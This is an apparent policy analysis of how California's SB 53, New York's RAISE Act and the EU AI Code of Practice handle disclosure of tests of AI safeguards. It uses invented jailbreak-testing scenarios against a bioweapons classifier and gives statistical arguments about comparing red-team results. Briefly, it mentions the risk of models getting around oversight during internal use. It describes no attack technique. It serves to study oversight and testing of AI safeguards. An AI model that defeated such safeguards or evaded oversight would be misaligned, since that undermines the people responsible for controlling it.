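Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include a way to contact the developer, basic facts about the model, and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. These restrictions are the only item close to a safeguard. A developer might state that its terms forbid weapons work, or that only verified researchers may use the model for virology, but it wouldn't have to explain how it enforces these rules.

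A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model, conducted under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for the model

The statute requires only large frontier developers to include this second set of items, among them risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both give the misleading impression that all frontier developers must include risk assessments. A summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini correctly limits the duty to large developers.

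A developer doesn't need to write a separate report if it includes the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. The rule therefore limits paperwork but leaves existing differences between system cards in place. The same Assembly committee complained in September that these cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make some models look safer than others when they aren't.

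The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and each large developer describes in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A developer that weakened its classifier six months after release could argue that it didn't need to publish a new report because the model itself hadn't changed. The law also doesn't require an update when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Either event could require an updated Model Report under the EU code.

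### Do safeguard test results have to appear?

SB 53 doesn't require developers to test their safeguards in any particular way. It is not obvious whether a large developer would have to publish the outside firm's findings from the invented example (two successes in 200 hours) if it had them.

SB 53's wording supports a narrow reading under which a developer need not publish the results of its safeguard tests. The developer's report must summarise "assessments of catastrophic risks" and their results, but the same section treats safeguard testing separately. The framework item on third parties distinguishes assessing "the potential for catastrophic risks" from assessing "the effectiveness of mitigations". Another item has the developer apply mitigations based on an assessment of capabilities, so that assessment comes first. On this reading, the developer would have to summarise a finding that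 its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A classifier added in response would fall among the "other steps" taken under the framework, and the law requires a summary of those steps but doesn't mention their results.

The bill's history also supports the narrow reading. The July version expressly required the results of "any risk mitigation assessment", but legislators later removed those words. Courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the legislature decided against the requirement. Three business groups wanted further changes but welcomed the September amendments for changing the level of detail in the framework and switching to summaries in the transparency report.

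The best evidence for a broader reading is the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The committee was analyzing the amended text, but still wrote that the report must include the results of risk assessments, "mitigation steps, and evaluations of their effectiveness". Courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear. However, the committee may have carried this sentence over from its description of the earlier bill. The same analysis also lists the report's contents clause by clause, using only the narrower wording.

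A more convincing argument that classifier tests are part of the risk assessment starts from the definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to the risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to mass harm. The developer deploys the model with the classifier attached, so estimating the risk of that deployment requires considering how often the classifier fails. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings call for standardised and objective reporting.

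In practice, the answer probably depends on the developer's framework, because the report only has to cover assessments conducted under it. The same 200-hour test could lead to three different duties:

- If the framework defines the risk assessment as a test of the model with all its safeguards on, the firm's findings are results of the assessment, and the developer must summarise them.
- If the framework provides for a capability assessment without safeguards and makes an outside test of the classifier a separate condition of release, the developer must report that it had the classifier tested. It probably doesn't have to report the outcome.
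- If the framework promises a classifier and mentions outside testing only as something the company may do, the developer must report the classifier but can probably leave out the test.

The narrow reading therefore seems better as a general rule, except for developers whose frameworks make safeguard tests part of the risk assessment. Oddly, under this reading, a developer that assesses the risk of its model as customers actually use it has to disclose more than one that assesses only the model's raw capabilities.

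Even where the exception applies, the law requires only a summary. A developer might comply by writing, "Outside testers found some weaknesses, and we judged the remaining risk to be low." The public would then learn the general result but not the 200 hours or the two successes, and couldn't compare this classifier with other developers' classifiers.

### Risks outside the definition

The framework and the risk summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so developers can leave out safeguards against anything else. The definition of catastrophic risk is fairly broad for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one. A classifier that blocks such assistance is clearly within the law's scope.

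For cyberattacks, the definition covers only conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal asks a model for code that exploits a flaw in power grid software, then edits and runs the code himself, the model has assisted with a cyberattack but hasn't carried one out unsupervised. On the most natural reading, the attack falls outside the definition even if the damage exceeds a billion dollars.

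Commentators describe the clause in similar terms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists an "autonomous cyberattack", and Americans for Responsible Innovation refers to "autonomous criminal activity". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a clause-by-clause summary on an online forum, calls the whole category "autonomous crime". Wilson Sonsini quotes the human oversight condition in full. These are shorthand descriptions rather than legal arguments, so they are only modest support.

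The July bill is better evidence. It covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Legislators later dropped the reference to assistance there but kept it in the clause on weapons, which is hard to explain unless they meant to treat the two kinds of misuse differently.

The act's findings provide some evidence for the other side. They list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that prompted the law, and mention malicious uses as well as malfunctions. The September committee analysis also notes that a frontier model can write the code for a virus. But findings explain why legislators acted and don't usually override a definition this specific.

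The boundary is still unclear because the act doesn't define "meaningful". If the criminal gives an AI agent a target in the evening and comes back the next morning, the agent has probably acted without meaningful oversight, even though a person started the attack. If he approves each step but barely reads it, it is harder to say whether his oversight is meaningful. A developer that describes its classifier as a safeguard against unsupervised attacks may also disclose much of what protects against supervised ones. It could still leave out safeguards that work only against human hackers, such as identity checks for people who want help with exploits.

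The harm must also come from a "single incident". In July the bill also included the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to add up the harm from a campaign of attacks. If a gang used a model to extort $20 million from each of a hundred companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that each attack was a separate incident and far below the threshold.

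Another exclusion covers information that people can find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore doesn't have to report on how its classifier handles textbook microbiology. The exclusion shouldn't cover personal guidance, such as helping someone work out why their culture keeps dying. The committee made a similar distinction in September when it contrasted a search engine, which can point a person to facts about deadly pathogens, with a model that combines those facts and guides the person through making one. Developers will be the first to judge which answers are similar enough to public sources, and some may interpret the exclusion broadly.

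A developer's framework may cover more than the definition requires, such as human-directed hacking, but it is unclear whether the duty to comply would apply to those additional promises. The law requires developers to follow their frontier AI framework, which it defines as protocols for catastrophic risk. A company that broke a promise about human-directed hacking could argue that this part of its document fell outside the legal definition of a framework.

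### Redactions

Developers may redact their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A developer could publish that an outside firm had attacked the classifier for 200 hours and then add, "We have removed a description of two successful attacks because it would help others repeat them." Readers would at least know that attacks had succeeded. Under the EU code, a signatory can remove sensitive material from its public summary and has no equivalent duty to disclose the removal.

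In a joint letter that the committee quoted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to this requirement, arguing that a better law would not require developers to disclose confidential information. But without some explanation, readers couldn't tell whether a developer had hidden a test result or never run the test.

The redaction rule has a significant weakness where the law requires only summaries, because leaving a number out of a summary may not count as redaction. A developer could write that testing "identified some weaknesses" without giving the number of successful attacks, and regard this as ordinary summarising. The duties to explain redactions and retain the redacted information for five years would then not apply to the missing number.

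### What the state receives in confidence

A model that a company uses only internally doesn't need a transparency report. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. A red-teaming firm could therefore test the model for months before the report was due. But releasing the model to a small group of partners for their ordinary work would count as deployment, and the report would be due by then.

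Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster response agency, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries could include how well safeguards work against an employee who misuses the model, but the act doesn't list their contents. The framework must also describe how the developer manages the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms during internal use.

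The public can't see the summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the act exempts these documents from California's public records law. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments.

Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office. A jailbreak alone isn't one, so a developer normally has nothing to report if someone defeats the classifier and no harm follows. If the jailbreak leads to catastrophic harm, the developer reports the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Unlike the EU code, the act doesn't expressly require developers to analyze which safeguards failed.

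### Testing and audits in SB 1047

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required more of developers than SB 53 does. According to the committee's September analysis, developers would have had to assess before deployment whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harms, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to implement safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and the Attorney General could have requested unredacted records. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted information but has no comparable procedure for the state to request it.

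In *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, the law firm Fisher Phillips describes SB 53 as having "no rigid testing regime". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* is more critical, pointing out that the law neither mandates red-teaming nor specifies how developers should test their guardrails, and describing it as providing only "disclosure of intentions". That is a reasonable description of what the law guarantees about safeguards, but a bit harsh on the law as a whole, since large developers have to follow their frameworks and summarise the results of their risk assessments.

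After the July hearing, legislators amended SB 53 to require annual independent audits starting in 2030, with a high-level summary for the Attorney General, but they removed the requirement in September. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, so a company that promised only a weak classifier and installed one could have passed.

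## How does New York's RAISE Act differ from California's law?

New York's law is now close to California's SB 53, but it started out much stricter about safeguards. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep detailed records of their tests and to put appropriate safeguards in place. Legislators replaced it in chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, before any developer had published a report under it. The two laws now differ mostly in the wording of one duty and in how each state administers its law.

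### Test records and safeguards in the first version

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act as S6953-B. An earlier Senate version, S6953-A, sets out the duties in full, though small details may differ from the version that passed. Under S6953-A, a large developer had to record "information on the specific tests and test results" behind its assessments of a frontier model before deploying it, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

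For the invented biological weapons classifier, the developer would have had to record the outside firm's 200 hours and two full answers, along with the ten requests, the scoring rules, the model version, a description of the testers' tools and the fact that account bans were off. Another firm could then have run the same procedure on a competitor's model, though two teams of human testers would rarely get exactly the same result, since one may be more skilled or luckier.

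Developers only had to record this information "as and when reasonably possible". They had to keep it for five years beyond the model's deployment, but they didn't have to publish it. State officials could request a nearly unredacted copy of the developer's safety protocol, but the print had no similar provision for the test records. Each developer could also choose its own tests, so the duty wouldn't have produced a common measure of safeguard strength. It would still have preserved the information an outsider needs to apply one developer's test to another developer's model.

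A separate clause required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes that a model committed with limited human intervention. Developers also couldn't deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. PYMNTS also describes this prohibition in its account of the signed act. The words "appropriate" and "unreasonable" left much room for interpretation. Even so, a developer would have had trouble defending the release of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen and had no classifier and only light refusal training.

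The first version was also stricter about vague promises. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the safety protocol had to include compliance requirements specific enough for others to determine whether the developer had followed them. A developer would probably have had to commit to something like a set number of hours of red-teaming, rather than just promise "robust" filters.

Under the earlier print, a universal jailbreak that defeated the classifier could have been reportable before anyone was hurt. The print's definition of a safety incident included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", provided the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the present law, as in California, a jailbreak normally becomes reportable only if serious harm follows.

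### What the amendment removed and added

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement text. Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original bill, introduced it in January 2026.

| | First version | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | No requirement |
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm | A framework that describes how the developer applies mitigations, which it must then follow |
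| Release | Prohibited if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The framework describes how the developer reviews the adequacy of mitigations before release |
| Checking promises | Requirements specific enough for a third party to check | No requirement |
| Public documents | Redacted safety protocol | Framework, plus a transparency report for each new model |

The change in the last row benefits the public. Under the first version, people outside the company could have read about the testing procedure but had no right to see the results. The amended law requires large developers to publish at least a summary of their risk assessments and the results. It's doubtful whether this includes tests of safeguards, for much the same reasons as in California.

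In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a lawyer named Borgia finds "a lot of similarities" between the original protocol and the new framework, and thinks the framework emphasizes risk assessment and mitigation more. This is a reasonable view of the two documents, but the duties to have appropriate safeguards and to keep replicable test records were separate from the protocol, and neither has an equivalent in the new text.

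### Why New York changed the law

When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that she approved it on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments.

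Her objection applies fairly well to the safeguard duty, because a developer couldn't easily know in advance which safeguards a court would consider appropriate. It is a weaker reason to drop the duty to keep test records, which was among the bill's more specific parts. Legislators could have kept that duty, or clarified what counted as enough detail.

New York's wish to match California explains the change better. In the signing announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark". SB 53 had already lost its reproducibility provision, so New York lost its own stronger provision when it copied California's enacted text.

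Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the tech industry lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), called alignment with California a positive step that would give companies clearer expectations across state lines.

The bill's sponsors also publicly supported the deal. Gounardes called it "an enormous win", and Assemblymember Alex Bores said it moved beyond SB 53 "in significant ways". His claim holds for incident reports, which are due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and for New York's new oversight office. But the amended law is hardly any stronger than California's on what developers must disclose about safeguards.

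### "Handles" and "approaches"

One difference in wording is relevant to safeguards. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. New York's codified text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, lists the same ten but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

A developer can describe its approach to outside testing in one sentence, such as "We work with independent experts where appropriate", but a detailed description should cover actual practice. For the invented classifier, it might say when the developer hires a firm, what access the firm gets, who reads its findings, and what happens if the classifier fails. Even a detailed framework wouldn't have to include the results of the firm's 200 hours of testing, because a framework describes standing procedures. The law doesn't define "in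 detail", so two developers could reasonably disagree about how much to write.

The lawyers who have compared the two acts don't seem to think the wording matters much. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as "identical". Davis Wright Tremaine paraphrases New York's list without mentioning "in detail", and focuses on incident deadlines and the new office's powers. Pozza and colleagues also give incident reporting as their example of a marked difference from California's law.

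New York's legislators copied most of California's section but changed the main verb and added a standard of detail, so "identical" is too strong a description of the text. California's legislators had deleted similar words from their own bill, but a New York court would probably try to give the new words some effect. If New York's attorney general challenged a framework with little detail, these differences would be an obvious basis for arguing that it doesn't comply.

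The lawyers may still be right in practice, because most large developers will want to publish one framework for both states, and they already had to write one for California by January 2026. They have little reason to expand that document if nobody objects to it. But if New York's office insists on more detail, California's readers will benefit too, because the same document will probably be on the same website.

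The detail requirement also applies only to the framework. Both states let developers summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. Here California's text slightly better supports an argument for fuller disclosure, because it requires courts to construe the act liberally and New York's does not.

New York also omits a sentence in California's law that encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The omission has no direct legal effect, because ignoring the encouragement doesn't break California's law. The framework New York requires from developers must still describe how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices". Those practices could eventually include a common way to report safeguard tests, if the industry agreed on one.

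The laws also differ slightly on the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York the office must agree to it. A developer that wanted to report only once a year on how it prevents employees from misusing an unreleased model would therefore need New York's consent.

### The disclosure statement

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a "disclosure statement" with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Despite its name, the document has little to do with safeguards. Section 1428 lists its contents:

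- the developer's identity and all the names under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its main owners, with a threshold of 5 percent for privately held companies and 50 percent for publicly traded ones
- three points of contact for questions from the government

A private company must also list anyone who held 5 percent or more in the previous five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the reported information changes materially or the model changes owners. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

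The office might be able to use the form to ask about safeguards, because it prescribes the form and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, this would let the office ask, for example, whether an outside firm has tested the developer's classifiers. A developer could reply that the four listed items show that legislators had in mind identifying and contact information. The office may not need to settle this, because the act separately allows it to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

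The statement is still useful for finding the documents that do cover safeguards, because the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed one, without their contact details. The public can't easily check whether a developer meets the thresholds for computing power and revenue, so the list would show which companies accept that they must publish a framework and full transparency reports.

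### What the office has done so far

Hochul announced the office in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The law firm Ogletree Deakins says its planned remit goes well beyond the RAISE Act and includes online safety, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. How much attention DIGIT can give frontier models will depend partly on its staff.

The office had no full-time employee until September, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months. According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль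 за ШІ*, the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to carry out the act but hadn't announced the office's final size.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), citing the office's website, says companies will also submit incident reports through a secure portal. The department has issued guidance on the internal-use summaries, which are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

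The office doesn't appear to have proposed any rules by the end of November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide that covers the portal and the quarterly deadlines, mentions guidance but no rules. So developers have no official explanation of what "in detail" means, although they must have a framework in place when the act takes effect.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. If a developer's framework mentions a classifier in one line, the centre may be able to attack the public model, but it won't have the company's test records to compare with its own results.

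The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no transparency report has been due under it yet. A model released in December 2026 would need a report in California but not in New York, unless the developer later modified it substantially.

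## Do the rules prescribe a common measure of safeguard strength?

No, none of the three texts specifies a metric for safeguards, a set of test questions, a minimum score, or a template for reporting results. They specify the subjects developers must write about, and the EU code also contains a fair amount on how carefully developers must test. But developers decide most of the details a reader would need to compare one company's safeguards with another's.

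The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a standard Model Documentation Form for the code's transparency rules, so that developers can record the necessary information in one place. The safety chapter lists what a Model Report must contain but provides no form for it, so each developer designs its own.

| | What the EU code fixes | What California and New York fix | What the developer chooses |
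|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | At least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risks of the listed kinds | Scenarios and requests to test |
| Attacker | Testers must at least match the relevant misuse actors | Nothing | Those actors' skill, time, money and tools |
| Test method | At least state-of-the-art techniques, with some open-ended testing of the model | Nothing | Scripts, human testers, bounties or a mixture |
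| Unit | Nothing | Nothing | Success rate, hours, number of jailbreaks, or words |
| Uncertainty | An appropriate safety margin | Nothing | Size of the margin; whether to give error ranges |
| Baseline | Comparison with the fully elicited model | Nothing | How to express the difference |
| Format | Contents of the Model Report; at least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Summaries, which may be part of a system card | Length, layout and level of detail |

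Even the topics differ between Europe and the states. Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. This definition covers models that help human hackers, which the state laws probably don't cover. The state laws also have no counterpart to harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A developer may therefore have to give the AI Office test results for a safeguard that it leaves out of its Californian report.

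### How far the EU code goes

The EU code comes closest to a common measure. Its measurable risk tiers, the comparison with the fully elicited model and the sample outputs give the AI Office concrete material to examine. Appendix 3.1 also requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary defines as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. The glossary's examples include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, repeating the test with stronger and weaker safeguards, and reporting how closely human graders agree.

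The invented biological weapons classifier shows why sample size matters. Testers got full answers to two of ten requests, a success rate of 20 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent. If they had succeeded with 40 of 200 requests, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be roughly 15 to 26 percent.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. Suppose an improved classifier cuts the attack success rate from 10 to 5 percent. A developer that runs 100 attacks on each version has only about a one in four chance of getting a statistically significant result. It would need around 435 attacks on each version to raise that chance to 80 percent.

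External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test differed from real use. In the invented example, the firm tested with account bans switched off, so the report should mention that real attackers would also have to get around them.

Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Developers can show it through outside replication, or by securely giving the AI Office their test data and code. Neither state law kept its provision on reproducibility.

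These definitions improve on a bare duty to test. CSET calls the safety chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, which seems fair. But the code has two weaknesses as a way of getting comparable results. The glossary offers sample size, statistical power and the rest only as examples of how a developer *may* show validity, so none of them is compulsory. And two developers can each run a rigorous, reproducible test and still get results that nobody can compare, because they used different attacks and counted different things as a success.

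If both developers gave the AI Office their data and code, the office could in principle run one developer's test on the other's model. The Code of Practice doesn't require developers to prove reproducibility by sharing data and code, and it doesn't provide for such a cross-check.

The code also specifies some of the effort that goes into testing. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days, or about a month, as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. It also suggests suitable qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The 20 days include designing the test, fixing bugs and analysing the results, so the testers might spend only a few of them attacking the safeguards.

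### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

Much of the code's remaining precision depends on a few defined terms. Measures are "appropriate" if they are suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether they follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

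None of these definitions specifies a particular test. If the AI Office thought a developer's method fell short of the forefront, it would have to argue from the research literature. Risk estimates don't have to be numerical either.

The definition of best practice does leave open a route to a common measure. If most developers came to accept one way of testing classifiers, it would become best practice under the code without anyone rewriting the text, and a developer that did less would have more to explain. Several things might encourage this:

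- The Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission's AI Office chairs, could discuss a shared way of testing.
- METR's example framework draws mainly on the safety chapter and has a separate heading for "Mitigation effectiveness". Companies that use this template would at least discuss the subject in the same place, though METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the code.
- Samwald and colleagues list public leaderboards among the ways a developer can monitor its model after release. A leaderboard applies one test to many models, but the code doesn't require developers to set one up or take part.

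All of this is voluntary, and developers with weak results have the least reason to adopt a measure that would reveal them.

### A defined thief and an undefined misuser

The code is much more specific about people who steal a model than about people who misuse it. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its protection against theft should withstand. The goal must cover "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these as an operation by attackers who

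- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

The glossary also defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory's goal must cover at least these thieves and may cover stronger ones.

For misuse, Appendix 3.2 requires only that testers at least match the ability of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" to bring out the model's capabilities. The developer writes the scenario, so it largely decides who the attacker is. One company might imagine a biology student who works alone with an ordinary chatbot account and gives up after a weekend, while another might imagine five trained biologists with a year and €200,000. The invented classifier, which held out for 31 hours, looks fairly good against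 the student but nearly useless against the group.

The same appendix limits this choice by calling for state-of-the-art elicitation, so a developer could hardly rely on beginners typing questions into a chat window. But the developer can still assume an attacker with modest capabilities when deciding how many hours of resistance are enough, and the code gives the AI Office no standard attacker against which to judge that choice.

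The drafters may have been more precise about theft because they had an existing scale for it. Their third draft required protection that met at least "RAND SL3", one of RAND's security levels. Misuse safeguards have no equally established scale.

Still, a standard attacker for misuse would be easy enough to define. For biological weapons, it might be one person with an undergraduate degree in biology, no experience with jailbreaks, three months, €5,000 and a paid account. Cyberattacks would need a different profile. Such a definition wouldn't determine how to run the test or what to count, but if two developers reported how many hours their safeguards resisted attack, both figures would at least refer to the same sort of attacker.

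### What changed after the third draft

The drafters published their third draft in March 2025, four months before the final code. The final code is stricter than the draft about testing safeguards but less strict about the form of the results.

| | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the safety framework | As much detail as the science allows, including how the developer will assess them and when they may fail | High-level description |
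| Standard for safeguards | State of the art and proportionate to the risk | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure |
| Assessing safeguards | Consider their effectiveness and robustness in the risk analysis | Evaluate their effectiveness with at least state-of-the-art techniques, in more depth where the release decision depends on them |
| Risk estimates | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers, words or both |
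| Safety margin | A number where possible | Any appropriate margin |
| Explaining the quality of tests in the Model Report | Larger developers explain the validity and reproducibility of each evaluation | No separate item; developers describe how they ran and scored evaluations |
| Sharing test methods | Larger developers share tools and best practices | A recital recognises the advantages of sharing |

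The change to testing is a clear gain. A developer could meet a commitment to "consider" robustness with a paragraph of reasoning, but Appendix 3.3 calls for evaluations under attack, such as jailbreaking or further training to remove refusals. Under the final Code, the Model Report must also include all relevant evaluation results and random samples, neither of which was in the draft's corresponding measure.

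Some of the provisions dropped from the draft would have made comparison easier. The draft required developers to use their best efforts to describe the main risks using "systemic risk indicators", quantitative metrics showing how close a model is to a risk tier. Each developer could still have chosen its own indicators, but a regulator can compare numbers more easily than verbal descriptions.

The duty on large developers to share their testing software might have helped even more, because smaller companies would probably have used it and several models would then have gone through the same tests. In the final code, signatories only recognise that sharing methods is efficient.

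The draft also required the results developers reported to the AI Office to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a leading journal. This was a slightly odd standard, since reviewers often disagree about what to accept. It wouldn't have produced a common measure, but it did refer to something outside the developer's own judgement.

The second draft went further on risk tiers, requiring signatories to define them on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". In the third draft, the chairs explain that they removed this requirement because it contradicted the flexibility to define tiers in different ways. That explanation is a little circular, because a fixed scale always limits flexibility, and the reason to have one is that being able to compare tiers may justify that limit.

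Such a scale would have measured risk rather than safeguards directly. But if every developer used the same tiers, a statement that safeguards reduced biological risk from tier four to tier two would mean roughly the same thing in every report. Under the final code, "tier two" can mean something different at each company.

### What the lawmakers said they wanted

The findings in New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate text), like those in California's SB 53, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure. In her message approving the New York bill, Governor Hochul said she had agreed with legislators to require developers to publish frameworks "with standardized criteria to promote transparency" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

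The enacted text appears to contain no such criteria. It requires every framework to cover the same ten subjects, but a reader would also need criteria for judging what the developer wrote about each one, such as whether outside experts had attacked the safeguards for a set number of hours.

Hochul may also have had in mind standardising the laws themselves. City & State (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53. Matching the two laws helps companies that would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules, but it does much less to help a reader compare two companies.

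California's clause on industry best practice fits poorly with the law's findings. Best practice would be the most natural source of a common standard, but in the text from Public.Law, disclosure at that level is "encouraged, but not required". A developer could publish a report that discloses far less than its competitors' reports and cite this clause if anyone complained.

The findings in both laws describe disclosures as mandatory, objective and standardized, but the laws' provisions meet some of these descriptions more fully than others. The disclosures are clearly mandatory. Their objectivity is supported mainly by a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the headings are standardized. A court might use the findings to interpret an unclear phrase, for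 example to decide whether a summary of "results" must contain any figures, but it couldn't derive a whole metric from them.

### Two results that nobody can rank

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, illustrate the practical effect. Their models are about equally capable in biology. Developer A runs 200 scripted attacks against its safeguards and reports that none succeeded. Developer B hires experts to attack its safeguards for 500 hours and reports that they found one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests.

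The true success rate could be above zero even if all 200 attempts failed. If it were p, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^200. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.5 percent, so A can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5 percent.

That bound assumes 200 independent attacks. Suppose A combined 40 harmful requests with five known jailbreaks. Each jailbreak probably succeeds or fails in much the same way on every request, so A has learned only that five methods failed. A's staff chose methods they already knew, so the five aren't a random sample of all jailbreak methods. Even if they were, zero successes out of five would be compatible with up to 45 percent of methods working.

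B's result is also imprecise. If experts find broad jailbreaks at a steady average rate, one find in 500 hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from one every 90 hours to one every 20,000 hours. Real testers probably don't find jailbreaks at a steady rate, since they learn as they go and eventually run out of ideas.

The two published results are compatible with either developer having the stronger safeguards, though a casual reader would probably choose A because zero is lower than one. A's safeguards might be much weaker: if B's experts had attacked A's model for 500 hours, they might have found four broad jailbreaks, or none. If B ran A's script, it could easily get zero successes out of 200 as well, because the jailbreak its experts discovered isn't in the script.

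Both developers could comply with the rules. In California and New York, A could write that testing found no successful attacks, and B could write that testers found one significant weakness. Neither would have to mention the 200 attacks or the 500 hours. They might not even have to report the results, since the state laws may not treat safeguard tests as part of the risk assessment.

Under the EU code, A would have more to explain. If the decision to release the model depends heavily on the safeguards, 200 scripted attacks may be too shallow a test. A would also need to do some open-ended testing. But if A can show that the model adds little risk even without safeguards, its test may well be enough. The AI Office would see the methods behind both results and could tell that B's test was more demanding, but it would need further testing to determine which safeguards were stronger.

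In the example, B spent far more on its test and got the worse headline result. A developer that expects readers to compare headline results therefore has a reason to run the easier test, or to publish the easier one if it has run both. The state laws' ban on misleading statements might cover an extreme case of selective reporting, but an accurate account of a weak test would be hard to challenge.

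### Why the drafters kept the measure open

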